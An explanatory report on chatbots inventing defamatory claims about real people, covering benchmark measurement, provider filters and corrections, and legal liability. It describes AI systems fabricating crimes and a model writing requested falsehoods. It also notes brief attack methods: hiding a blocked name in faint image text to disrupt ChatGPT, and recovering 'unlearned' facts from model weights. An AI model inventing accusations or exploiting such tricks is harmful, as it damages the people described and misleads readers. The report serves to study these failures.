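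AILuminate is the only one of these tests with a category for defamation. In *AILUMINATE*, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe version 1.0, whose official set contains 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of twelve hazards. MLCommons keeps the set secret so that developers can't train for it. Contractors wrote the prompts to represent malicious or vulnerable users. Some are direct requests for harmful content, and others use a simple trick, such as claiming to be a safety researcher.

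A system earns the top grade, "Excellent", if no more than 0.1% of its responses violate the standard, which for defamation means one response in a thousand. The other grades depend on how its violation rate compares with a reference rate, taken from the two best small, openly available models. A system earns "Good" if its rate is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate. If the reference models improve, the same violation rate could earn a worse grade later.

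Several language models jointly judge the responses, and people check only a small sample. Ghosh and colleagues designed this evaluator to miss as few violations as possible, and acknowledge that it therefore wrongly marks many safe responses as unsafe. If it did this to 1% of safe responses about defamation, a system with no violations would appear to have about ten per thousand responses and would miss the top grade. The same bias affects the reference systems' results, so grades based on comparison with those systems are more reliable than the raw percentages.

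Some responses are also easier to evaluate than others. If a user asks for a fake news story about a senator taking bribes and the chatbot writes one, the evaluator can recognise the violation from the request. But if a user asks an ordinary question about Elin Marsh and the answer mentions a fraud conviction, the evaluator cannot tell from the text whether the conviction is real. The standard also tells human annotators to treat truly ambiguous content as benign.

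A good defamation grade is therefore mainly evidence that a system resists people who want to smear somebody, and weaker evidence that it avoids accidental falsehoods. The benchmark also tests one prompt and one response at a time, whereas ChatGPT named Walters only after several exchanges.

MLCommons forbids developers from studying the tested topics and tuning a system to refuse questions about them, and a violation can lead to a permanent ban. This partly addresses the worry that the benchmark encourages refusing questions about real people, although enforcement relies on technical checks and on what developers declare.

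### Why a hundred clean answers prove little

Suppose a chatbot falsely accuses a particular man in 1 of every 500 answers about him. If a tester asks about him 100 times and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing no false accusation is 0.998^100, or about 82%.

| Independent answers checked | Chance of missing the accusation every time |
|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% |
| 100 | 82% |
| 500 | 37% |
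| 1,000 | 14% |
| 1,500 | 5% |

To be 95% sure of seeing the accusation at least once, the tester needs about 1,500 answers. If none of n answers contains the accusation, statisticians estimate with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 3 divided by n. A hundred clean answers are therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, if 10,000 people asked about the man, as might happen if he were in the news, about 300 of them could read the accusation.

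The first row applies to the Walters case, in which Riehl and Walters each tried once to reproduce the embezzlement story and failed. Two failed attempts are very weak evidence that the error was rare. Even if the chatbot produced the accusation one time in three, two attempts would both fail to reproduce it 44% of the time.

Real tests are usually less informative than the table suggests, because answers are not independent. If a model always picks its most probable words, asking the same question 100 times may produce the same answer 100 times. Wording also matters, since a question about a man's career may never produce an accusation that a question about his "legal problems" produces often. If a tester tries ten wordings ten times each, and the wording alone determines the result, the 100 answers are only as informative as ten, and the test has a 98% chance of missing a problem that affects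 1 wording in 500.

The same arithmetic applies to AILuminate's top grade, which has a limit of 0.1%. A system that produced defamatory responses to 0.3% of such prompts would still show no more than one violation in a test of 1,000 prompts about 20% of the time, even with a perfect evaluator.

### People without an answer key

Testing every individual this way is not feasible. A million people at 1,500 answers each would mean 1.5 billion answers, and somebody would have to check every accusation. But a researcher who wants only the average rate can sample people at random and ask the model about each one once. If 10,000 such answers contained five false accusations, the estimated rate would be 0.05%, with a plausible range of about 0.02% to 0.12%. That would be precise enough to compare two models whose rates differed greatly, but it would not show the rate for any one person.

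The hard part of measuring the rate is finding out which accusations are false. Researchers can check an accusation against a senator using court records and years of news coverage, but a private person's arrest may have left no public record, and in many countries outsiders can't look up criminal records. A lack of evidence online therefore doesn't prove an accusation false. This is one reason tests include so many famous people, about whom models make fewer mistakes.

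Researchers could recruit volunteers to check answers about themselves, as Monperrus did. He suggests extending his test to more researchers, but a panel of the general public would be more useful. The results would still be biased, because people with something to hide would probably not sign up, and a volunteer might deny a true accusation. Tests with invented names need no one's consent, and any conviction attributed to a person who doesn't exist must be made up. But these tests would not reproduce the problem of names that a model partly recognises.

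Testing models on obscure facts can partly substitute for measuring false claims about people. *Honesty & Hallucinations* describes results on ECLeKTic, a Google dataset built from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. Asked in 12 languages, Mythos Preview was wrong 12.1% of the time and replied that it was unsure 55.2% of the time. This encouraging result suggests that a strong model can often identify questions it can't answer reliably. However, even a subject with a Wikipedia article in only one language is better documented than most private individuals.

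Web search makes the rate harder to measure. AA-Omniscience tests models without it, so its results describe a model's memory, while many people now use chatbots that look things up. Search should help with a person who has an accurate page about him, but it can also cause errors, as it apparently did for Battle and Wolf River. Results with search also depend on the date, since a new article can change an answer even when the model stays the same. Testers of a search product need to record when and where they ran the test, and repeat it regularly.

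A company that deploys a model can also change the result through its standing instructions. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest than recent Claude models on a test of whether models contradict their own stated beliefs under pressure. When instructed to, it more often wrote falsehoods that it judged to be low in harm, such as the claim that the moon landing was faked. A rate measured with neutral instructions may therefore not hold for a gossip site's chatbot built on the same model.

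### Why incident counts are not rates

Incident databases and lists of lawsuits start from real harm, so they include the cases that benchmarks miss. But they have no denominator from which to calculate a rate. Li and colleagues classed 4% of incidents as defamation, but that is a share of reported incidents, not of answers, users or people described.

A count can even move in the opposite direction to the rate. If a provider halves the share of answers that contain false accusations while the number of answers triples, the number of false accusations rises by half. Reports might rise faster still if a well-known lawsuit prompts people to search for their own names, or fall if journalists lose interest in a familiar kind of story. Nobody can tell these explanations apart without knowing how many answers the system gave and what share of its errors people noticed and reported.

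It is also unclear what counts as one incident. Robby Starbuck's lawsuit against Google would probably be a single entry in a database, though it concerns 22 outputs. Holmen's complaint concerns one answer, which he read himself. Counting each case as one incident treats very different amounts of exposure as equal.

Incident reports are more useful as a source of test questions. A developer could take the prompts that produced the stories about Walters, Holmen and Wolf River, vary the wording, substitute the names of people in similar positions, and run each version a few thousand times before every release. The test would cover people whose names appear near crimes, lawsuits and investigations though they did nothing wrong. Hardly any published benchmarks deliberately sample such people.

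## Whether a false claim can be corrected once it is reported

A provider may not know how often its chatbot makes false accusations, but it knows about an accusation once somebody reports it. Such a report matters in the Munich ruling, Robby Starbuck's lawsuit against Google and the European right to rectification, and each is based on the assumption that the provider can then do something useful.

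A provider has five main options, and most of them hide a claim without removing whatever produced it:

| Method | Does it remove the claim? | Can rewording bring it back? | Effect on people with the same name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter the name | No, it hides every answer that contains the name | Yes, if the answer leaves out the name | Blocks them too |
| Block the specific claim | No, it hides the claim | Sometimes | May block true statements about them |
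| Add sources for the model to read | No, it gives the model contrary evidence | Yes, if the search misses the source | May add to the confusion |
| Edit the model or make it unlearn facts | Partly, and traces often remain | Often | May change answers about them |
| Retrain the model | Only if the claim came from the training text | Yes, if the model was guessing | Little direct effect |

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

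In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer" and instead ended the conversation with an error message. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five other names that triggered the same error: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. It attributes the error to a hard-coded filter that checked the model's output before the user saw it. The names did not trigger the error in OpenAI's tools for developers, so the model itself could presumably still write whatever had led to the complaints.

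ChatGPT accused Hood, an Australian mayor, of bribery when he had actually exposed wrongdoing. He threatened to sue and gave OpenAI 28 days to act, and in April 2023 the company agreed to filter out the false statements. Turley, a law professor, had written about a sexual harassment scandal that ChatGPT invented, along with a non-existent Washington Post article. He did not sue, and he says OpenAI never contacted him. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had explained online how to use European law to make ChatGPT delete his data, according to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names*. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know why Zittrain and Faber were on the list of banned names.

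OpenAI lifted the block on Mayer's name within days, saying that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. The other blocks remained at the time. In a press report that the AI Incident Database reproduces, a company spokesman said only that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people "to protect their privacy".

The filter probably protected Hood from the most likely harm, that somebody would type his name and read that he went to prison. But it also prevented users from learning that he was the whistleblower, and it affected everyone else called Brian Hood. As Ars Technica points out, a teacher with a pupil named David Mayer, another blocked name, could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. People could also abuse the filter. Riley Goodside, an engineer, interrupted a session by hiding Mayer's name in faint type in a picture of an equation, and a website owner could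 have kept ChatGPT from reading a page by adding a blocked name to it.

Techdirt considers this the cheapest way for a company to avoid nuisance threats, though it does not think the approach can last. A list of six names is a minor inconvenience, but a list of 100,000 would make a chatbot useless for many ordinary tasks.

### Blocking one claim

A narrower filter would block the accusation but still allow the person's name. The law professor Eugene Volokh sketches one in *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy. The provider keeps a table of assertions it knows are false. After the model writes an answer, separate software compares it with the table and deletes any match. The provider writes the software once and adds a row for each new complaint, without changing the model.

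In Hood's case, the row would combine his name with a bribery conviction. A simple word search would miss "Hood served time over the banknote affair" and wrongly block "Hood exposed officials who took bribes and went to prison", the kind of sentence a true account would contain. Software that compares meanings would handle both sentences better but make other mistakes. Volokh accepts that any such filter would block some legitimate statements and miss some false ones.

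Even an imperfect filter could prevent most of the harm. Suppose a chatbot makes a false accusation in 1 of every 500 answers about a man, and 10,000 people ask about him. About 20 of them would read the accusation. A filter that caught 95% of those answers would reduce that to about one.

People who share a name are harder to protect. Jeffery Battle, the Air Force veteran, would want Microsoft to block the claim that he went to prison for seditious conspiracy, but that claim is true of Jeffrey Leon Battle. The filter would have to determine which man an answer was about, and the text the veteran complained about had merged their biographies.

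The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form* suggests that in 2024 OpenAI could not, or would not, filter out one false detail about a person separately from the rest. When the public figure behind noyb's first complaint asked the company to correct his birth date, it replied that it could not correct it without affecting its filtering of all information about him.

### Giving the model something better to read

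A chatbot that searches the web may stop repeating a false claim once someone publishes a page that refutes it. The provider can also add the correct fact to the model's instructions. Neither step changes the model itself, and the first works only if the chatbot searches, finds the page and reads it correctly.

After Starbuck sued Google, Penley, an editor at Fox News, reported Gemini's answer to the question of whether Starbuck had been accused of crimes. The answer was that he had, but that the accusations were "primarily reported as false claims" generated by AI systems. This is much better than an invented conviction, but the answer opens by confirming that there are accusations, and a hurried reader might stop there.

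Someone like Elin Marsh, the fictional vet, has no press coverage to correct the record. She would have to publish a page denying a fraud conviction that few people had heard of, which might spread the rumour. An accurate source doesn't guarantee an accurate summary either, since the Google summary about James Keene allegedly cited an accurate Wikipedia page.

### Changing what the model has learned

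Researchers have tried to change a model's answer to a particular question by editing a small part of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues tested one such method, ROME, by inserting invented facts into GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model. After the edits, the invented answer was more probable than the original one for 96% of reworded prompts. The edits also did some damage to answers about similar subjects, where the correct answer was more probable than the invented one in 75% of cases, down from 78% before.

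Correcting errors that models actually make turned out to be harder. For a 2024 benchmark called HalluEditBench, Baixiang Huang and colleagues collected more than 6,000 hallucinations from open models and tested methods for correcting them. Methods that had scored close to 100% on older tests did far worse. Most also barely improved the answers to reworded versions of the question, or made those answers worse. The exception was a method that puts the correct fact in the prompt without changing the model's weights.

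Unlearning methods try to make a model lose information instead of replacing it. The main worry is that the information stays in the weights, where the model no longer uses it but somebody can recover it. Three experiments support this:

| Experiment | How the researchers tried to recover the information | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vaidehi Patil, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal, 2023 | They inspected the model's internal activity or reworded the question | They recovered "deleted" facts up to 38% of the time |
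| Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger, 2024 | They retrained the model on some of the removed facts and tested it on others | The model regained 88% of its earlier accuracy |
| Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | They stored the weights with less precision, a common way to make a model cheaper to run | The model retained 83% of the "forgotten" knowledge, compared with 21% at full precision |

Most of these attacks require access to the model's weights, which ChatGPT's users do not have, so the risk from an ordinary question is lower than these figures. But anyone can reword a question. The models tested were also small and are now old, and the large developers may have better unpublished methods.

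A more basic problem is that the unlearning experiments remove facts that a model learned from text, whereas ChatGPT presumably made up the murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen. If a developer deleted the true facts about him, such as his home town, but the model still recognized his name, it would have even less information to draw on and might make up more. A developer could instead insert the fact that he has no murder conviction, but the model could still falsely claim that he committed fraud. And because editing methods generally find a person by name, an edit for one Holmen could affect answers about another.

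Retraining has the same limitation. A developer can leave the news report that wrongly said Marsh had lost her licence out of the training data, but retraining a large model for one complaint would be far too expensive, so the developer would normally wait for the next model. If the model invented the claim, there is no source to leave out, and the new model may guess again, perhaps differently. Training a model to decline to answer more often would do more good, because it also protects people who never complain.

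A correction made by editing a model's weights does not carry over to its successor, so the developer has to repeat it. A filter outside the model can stay in place when the model is replaced, which is probably one reason companies have relied on filters.

### What the companies offer

OpenAI has the most detailed procedure. According to its *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, anyone, with or without an account, can ask the company to keep information about them out of ChatGPT's answers. On the request form, OpenAI asks for proof of identity, detailed reasons and links to the chats in question. It then weighs the person's privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest, considering factors such as the person's role in public life and how sensitive the information is.

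Two of these conditions can be difficult for the subject of a false claim to meet. A person who heard about an accusation from a neighbour has no link to the neighbour's chat. OpenAI also says it "cannot independently investigate disputed facts", so it relies on whatever evidence the person sends. Marsh could send a letter from the licensing board, but proving that something never happened is harder.

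The removal page does not offer a way to replace a false statement with a true one, though OpenAI's privacy policy mentions correction, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) says that in 2024 the company received 76,626 correction requests worldwide, denied 1,066 and took less than 72 hours on average to respond. The figures do not separate requests about ChatGPT's answers from requests about users' own account details. The company says it may deny a request when it cannot verify the account, which suggests that most requests were about accounts.

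Anthropic acknowledges that its training data contains some personal details, and that people may have rights to object to their use or have them erased or corrected. In a passage of its privacy policy that ConductAtlas quotes, Anthropic also promises "a reasonable effort" to correct factual errors about a person in its models' output, but warns that the complexity of the models may make this impossible. The passage is frank, but it gives the person no way to tell whether the effort was reasonable.

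It is harder to find a Google channel suited to correcting a false claim. Google's process for people whose likeness appears in AI-generated images or videos excludes removal requests, which it refers to a general page for reporting illegal material. For search results, Google's *Remove content about you on exploitative sites* says that a successful request stops a particular web address from appearing, and that other legal complaints go through the company's Legal Help Center. Removing an address does not help when the linked page is accurate and only the AI Overview is wrong. A false claim can also remain after a complaint or a claimed fix, as the Munich publishers and Wolf River found.

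Microsoft has a "Report a Concern" form for Bing that anyone can use. In its guide for product teams, Microsoft also recommends feedback buttons inside chatbots, but these are more useful to the person asking the question than to the person described in the answer.

None of these companies promises to tell a person which method it used, or to check later whether the claim has come back.

### Keene's complaints to Google

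James Keene says he reported the false claims about him three times, so his lawsuit is a better test of what reporting achieves than the case of Mark Walters, who never complained to OpenAI. According to the court opinion that Reason reprints, Keene alleges that at least four AI Overviews made false statements about him between May 24 and June 27, 2025. According to two of them, he was serving life without parole, in one case for murdering three women. A third included the statement that he "was convicted of drug trafficking", and a fourth gave Butner, North Carolina, as the place where he was serving a life sentence. The first three allegedly appeared in searches for his net worth.

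Keene says he complained on May 27, on May 31 and after June 27, and that Google apologised each time and blamed its AI.

On September 14, 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in Chicago let Keene's case against Google proceed over the three statements about a life sentence. Google argued that its overviews carry a warning that they may include mistakes. Keene replied that his lawyer's test searches had shown no warning, and Durkin left that dispute for later. He rejected the argument that a link to an accurate page cures a false summary. Google had also relied on Walters's defeat, but Durkin distinguished the journalist in that case, who chose to use a chatbot and had seen it invent things, from an ordinary person who types a name into a search engine to find facts.

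Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14. Bot Mutiny reports that it adds four statements from 2026. A filter that blocked only the claim about a life sentence would have caught one of them:

| Alleged date | Alleged statement | Would the filter have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| June 15 | He is serving life without parole in Butner | Yes |
| July 8 | He was a "successful drug/gun dealer" | No |
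| September 27 | He is a "former drug-dealing kingpin" | No |
| September 28 | He received ten years in 1996 for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy | No |

If Keene can prove it, the June statement is the most damaging for Google, because it is nearly identical to one he says appeared a year earlier. The others are new claims that mix truth with alleged falsehood. Keene did receive a ten-year sentence for a drug conspiracy, but he says he never sold guns and never faced a weapons charge. He could not have reported these new claims before Google's system produced them, but he had warned the company in his earlier complaints that its summaries of his criminal record were unreliable.

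The difference matters because the case treats Keene as a limited public figure, who must prove actual malice. He argues that seventeen months of inaction after his complaints shows it. The amount he wants is unclear because the complaint asks for at least $2.5 million on its first page and "$250.000.000" in a later passage, with full stops where commas would normally go. Google had not responded to the new complaint by mid-October, and no court has decided whether any of the allegations are true.

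### Liability that begins with a complaint

Under Volokh's proposal, whether a company is liable for knowing or reckless falsehood would depend on how it responds to a complaint. He thinks it highly unlikely that a company knows, when it designs a model, which false claims the model will make about whom. Once a person points out that a quotation does not exist or that there is no record of a prosecution, somebody at the company does know. If the company then fails to take reasonable steps fairly promptly and its system repeats the claim, Volokh would treat that as knowing or reckless falsehood, which is enough for liability even to a public figure. If it does take reasonable steps, it should not be liable on that basis, even if a reworded version gets through. Negligence claims would be treated separately.

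Volokh draws on two older rules. In *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton*, the US Supreme Court held that a newspaper could be liable for deliberately avoiding the truth. Nobody at the paper had listened to tapes that might have cleared the man it accused. Bookshops can also be liable for selling a book once they know it is defamatory. He argues that an AI company should be at least as responsible as a bookshop, since it built the system that wrote the claim.

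The law on this is less settled than the analogies suggest. Volokh (2021), in *The Duty Not to Continue Distributing Your Own Libels*, found that courts had not agreed on whether a publisher must remove its own online article after learning that it is false. A chatbot may be an easier case because it generates the accusation anew each time, so repeating it after a complaint is a new statement. In October 2025, The Volokh Conspiracy suggested that Google's continuing to make the claims about Starbuck after it had "actual knowledge" might be enough for actual malice. In July 2026, Adams accepted a similar argument at the first stage of that case. Google had objected that Starbuck did not explain how it could have fixed the problem, but she found no binding authority requiring him to explain this in his complaint.

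*When ChatGPT Lies* (2026), advice to claimants from the law firm Benesch, calls a single hallucination "a hard case" and recommends looking for repeated output, earlier notice and a failure to correct it.

Volokh would also make the company prove that blocking is impractical. He thinks a firm whose model can pass a bar exam can probably check whether an answer links a particular name to an embezzlement conviction. His view seems right for a claim reported in exact words, but less obviously right for one like Keene's that keeps changing.

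### Requests to suppress the truth

A duty to block on request also encourages people to suppress true statements. Someone convicted of fraud can send the same letter as an innocent person. Suppose a company thinks there is a 1% chance that refusing a request will lead to a lawsuit costing $500,000. Refusing then costs $5,000 on average, while blocking one sentence costs almost nothing. The company would have good reason to grant nearly every request without checking it, and users would never know that true information had been blocked.

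A company that blocked every statement Keene complained about would have hidden one that was close to the truth. The four statements included one that he had a drug trafficking conviction. He did have a drug conspiracy conviction, though it was later expunged, and Durkin did not let the claim over that statement proceed. Checking each request properly would be expensive, and Volokh accepts in a later Volokh Conspiracy post, *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, that allowing such lawsuits at all will produce many more claims, "sound or not". Techdirt would avoid the problem by placing liability on users who publish or act on a chatbot's output without checking it, but that would not help an applicant whose landlord quietly believes the claim.

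Volokh would apply the duty mainly to claims that appear in neither the training data nor any source on the internet, so a politician could not use it to block mention of a conviction that newspapers had covered. If a model accurately reports an allegation from a credible source and the subject disputes it, he is inclined to think the company should not have to investigate.

This limit removes much of the danger. When a model has no source for an accusation, blocking it deprives readers only of a guess that they had no good reason to rely on, even if it happened to be right. The company can also search for a source itself without deciding who is telling the truth. Some true statements would still be blocked, such as one about a conviction recorded only in a paper archive, but a chatbot would be very unlikely to have that information.

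This disadvantages people when the false accusation against them does have a source. Marsh could make a company block the invented fraud conviction, but she would have to persuade the news site to correct its mistaken report that she lost her licence before she could make the company block that claim too.

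## Which party in the supply chain is responsible

Several parties can contribute to one false claim, so Elin Marsh, the fictional vet, might need corrections from both a news site and a chatbot company. Suppose the site accurately reports that the licensing board struck off another vet at her clinic. A pet insurer's website has a chatbot that helps customers find a vet, which the insurer buys from a search company that uses a separate developer's model. A clinic owner considering hiring Marsh asks the chatbot about her and reads that she lost her licence. He posts this in an online group for local vets, and two other clinics cancel interviews with her.

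| Party | What it controls | What it can know | What evidence Marsh could obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| News site | Its report and any correction | Whether the report is accurate | The page and archived copies |
| Model developer | Training, testing and how readily the model abstains | General error rates, but rarely this sentence | Test results, usually only through a lawsuit |
| Search company | Which pages the model reads, filters and the complaints process | The question, the pages and the answer, if it keeps logs | Its replies to her complaints, and logs through a lawsuit |
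| Pet insurer (deployer) | The chatbot's instructions and the topics it covers | How customers use it and what they report | Chat logs and contracts, usually only through a lawsuit |
| Clinic owner as user | The question | Whether he has any other source for the claim | A screenshot or testimony, if he cooperates or a court orders it |
| Clinic owner as republisher | What he posts | Whether he checked it | The post |

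One company often has several roles in the supply chain. Google develops the model behind its AI Overviews, runs the search and displays the answer, so James Keene had only one company to sue.

The news site did nothing wrong here, and publishers can also be victims. Quinn Emanuel notes that the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and others have brought trademark claims against AI companies for attributing generated text to them.

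The developer could have trained the model to abstain more often, and the search company could have compared the answer with the page. The pet insurer probably had the easiest precaution available. A chatbot for finding a vet has little need to discuss disciplinary history, so the insurer could have configured it to link to the licensing board's register instead.

None of these companies knew about the sentence before the clinic owner read it. Even within one company, it can be hard to say who knew what. Google objected that Robby Starbuck's warning letters had gone to its legal department rather than to the people responsible for the outputs. Adams called running such tools "certainly a team effort" and was not convinced, at that early stage, that the team excluded the lawyers.

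Marsh needs to show that somebody else read the claim, so the clinic owner may be her most important witness. According to Bot Mutiny, Keene's amended complaint names people who allegedly saw the same or similar results. Starbuck described two people who had approached him but did not name them, and his lawyer acknowledged in court that he would eventually need their names and testimony.

Without a witness, Marsh would depend on company logs. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025), an article by two lawyers, reports that one federal court has ordered an AI company to preserve user logs. The article advises companies to record prompts and outputs as evidence of good faith. Those records could also help Marsh, so a company that expects to lose has a reason to keep them only briefly.

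The clinic owner did not defame anyone by asking a question. If he had asked the chatbot why Marsh lost her licence, he would have supplied the falsehood himself. Posting the answer is different because, under the traditional rule, someone who repeats an accusation is as liable as the person who first made it. He could not excuse himself by saying that the accusation came from the chatbot, although in the United States a federal statute may protect him.

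### Whether Section 230 covers generated text

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating the provider or user of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from another "information content provider", meaning anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. If a reader posts a lie about Marsh below the news site's report, she can sue the reader but generally not the site.

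Since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), US courts have generally applied this protection even when a service knew about a falsehood and left it online. If it covered AI answers, complaints to the provider, including Keene's three, would have little legal force.

The argument against Section 230 protection starts with the statute's definition of a content provider. When a model invents a conviction, no one else has provided that information, and the company whose system wrote the sentence is at least partly responsible for creating it. Courts often ask whether a service "materially contributed" to what makes the content unlawful, and composing the false accusation seems as material a contribution as there could be. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said it does not cover generative AI. Their view does not bind courts, but it matches the statute's text.

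The argument for protection is stronger when a system summarises other people's pages. Search engines have long had immunity for their results. *Stearns v. Google*, an August 2025 decision excerpted in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog, applied this immunity to a search engine's handling of "content created by others". Automated excerpts have also been protected. Colin O'Kroley found a Google result that placed the words "indecency with a child" next to his name. The words came from a different case, listed before his on a page of court decisions. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google because its automated trimming of the page had not materially contributed to the content.

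AI Overviews could be defended as longer excerpts in different words. This defence is persuasive if the summary accurately paraphrases a page that is itself wrong, since the false information came from the page's author. It is much less persuasive if the summary combines two neighbouring items into a claim that O'Kroley committed the offence. Readers had to misread the excerpt to reach that conclusion, whereas the summary would state it outright.

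In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley argue that the answer depends on how a system works, and that AI should not have categorical immunity. In Marsh's case, a court would need to know which pages the system fetched and whether any contained the claim. Those facts are in the search company's logs, so courts may find it hard to decide the question before the parties exchange evidence.

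A rule based on these details would also affect how companies design their systems. If companies are immune when they quote a page but not when they rewrite it, they have a reason to quote more, which would prevent some invented claims. But they would also have a reason to leave out helpful context, such as a note that a court later cleared the person.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects platforms when they arrange and present other people's speech. Bloomberg Government regards the decision as an early roadmap for defending AI companies' publishing choices, but the decision could also hurt those companies. Later that year, in a case against TikTok, a federal appeals court reasoned that Section 230 does not protect a platform's recommendations if they are the platform's own speech. A company that claims an AI overview as its own expression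 would find it harder to argue that somebody else provided the information.

Section 230 could also protect parties further down the chain. If the search company is the information content provider, the pet insurer and the clinic owner can argue that they only passed on information from another provider. The more clearly a court holds the search company responsible for the words, the stronger this defence becomes. California's Supreme Court accepted this kind of argument in 2006 for a woman who had reposted another person's article online. The defence is weaker for the insurer if its own instructions helped to produce the claim, and for the clinic owner if he added to it.

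Courts have had few chances to settle this. In its motion to dismiss Starbuck's case, Google argued about damages, publication and actual malice, not Section 230. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts allowed the state's lawsuit over Instagram's allegedly addictive design to continue. Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026) reports that the court attributed the alleged harm to the design, not the content of posts.

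Bloomberg Government expects claimants to make a similar argument about AI, calling a system defective because it predictably generates harmful falsehoods. The comparison with Instagram is imperfect because the harm to Marsh comes from the content of a particular sentence. Calling the claim something other than defamation may not avoid the fault requirement either. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court required a public figure to prove actual malice even though he was suing for emotional distress.

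Congress could settle whether Section 230 protects companies from claims over generative AI. In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have removed the protection for such claims. It did not pass in that Congress. In 2025, Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and allow lawsuits over defective ones. But removing immunity would only take away a defence. Mark Walters would still have lost under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, because his case was decided without any ruling on Section 230.

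### Gemma and Senator Blackburn

All of this assumes a company still runs the system that produced the claim. Google's Gemma models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them without Google. Google also offered them on AI Studio, a website where developers try out models.

In October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee complained to Google's chief executive that the company's Gemma model had invented an allegation of sexual misconduct against her. The model's answer dated the supposed events to a 1987 campaign for the state senate, but she ran in 1998. She wrote that the links in the answer led to error pages and unrelated articles, and that nobody had ever made such an accusation.

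*Google Suspends Gemma AI After Defamation Incident Involving U.S. Senator*, a machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, reports that Google removed Gemma from AI Studio. Google explained that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions, and that it had never intended the model as a consumer product. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's API.

Google's explanation has some merit, since a small model without web search is a poor source of facts about anyone. But the website let a user ask the question and displayed an answer, and the accusation looked the same whatever Google had intended. Removing the model from the website closed one place where people could obtain the claim but did not correct it.

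Google could not do even that for copies people had already downloaded. A downloaded model is a set of files that can run on a computer with no connection to Google, so Google cannot see what people ask the model, block an answer or install a corrected version. Google can publish a better model, but nobody has to switch to it, and people also share altered copies of the old one. A licence may forbid defamatory use, but Google would have to find the person breaking it and then enforce it.

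A publisher that withdraws a libellous book has a similar problem with the copies it has sold, but those copies all contain the same sentence, which the publisher could have checked. A downloaded model can generate a new false claim years later, about someone who was unknown when the developer released the model.

The person who runs a downloaded copy controls most of what happens after the download, including whether to add search or a filter. The developer had its best chance to act before release, when it could have tested whether the model invented crimes when users asked about politicians, and trained it to decline more often. Whether it took those steps would be a fair basis for judging its care, but it would be hard to call Google the publisher of a sentence that appears only on someone else's laptop.

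### What European liability law covers

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such lawsuits easier for people claiming compensation under national fault-based rules. It would have allowed courts to order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output.

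The presumption might have helped Marsh, who could hardly prove which missing precaution led to the false sentence. But she would still have had to prove a company was at fault, and a chatbot for finding vets would probably not have counted as high-risk. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further in not requiring fault. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI systems. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but courts can order disclosure and may presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

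But the directive does not list damage to reputation among the losses it covers. The covered losses are death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, with exceptions for professional property and data. The recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, state that purely economic loss and privacy infringements do not by themselves create liability. Marsh therefore could not recover for her cancelled interviews. A company like Wolf River Electric could not claim at all, because only natural persons can.

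A man who developed diagnosed depression after a chatbot called him a murderer might have a claim, but the provider could object that the harm came from information, which is not a product under the recitals. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach to the old directive in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper's health column. The column advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader injured her foot. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

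The man could reply that his complaint is about the software that wrote the accusation. That distinction seems reasonable, because a newspaper does not generate its own articles, but courts have yet to test it. He might face another obstacle if the model was open, since the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Litigants are likely to dispute whether that exemption covers weights that a large company gives away while selling related services.

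In practice, Europe's strictest liability rules for AI systems mostly exclude the most common harm from a false accusation, but the directive does not rule out other claims. Marsh could sue under national defamation law, as the Munich publishers did under German law. She could also use Article 82 of the GDPR, which allows compensation for non-material damage when a company breaks data protection law.

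### Who insures an invented accusation

A right to compensation is worth little if the responsible party cannot pay. Many businesses have a general liability policy that covers libel under the heading "personal and advertising injury". The pet insurer in Marsh's case might have expected its own policy to cover a claim about its chatbot.

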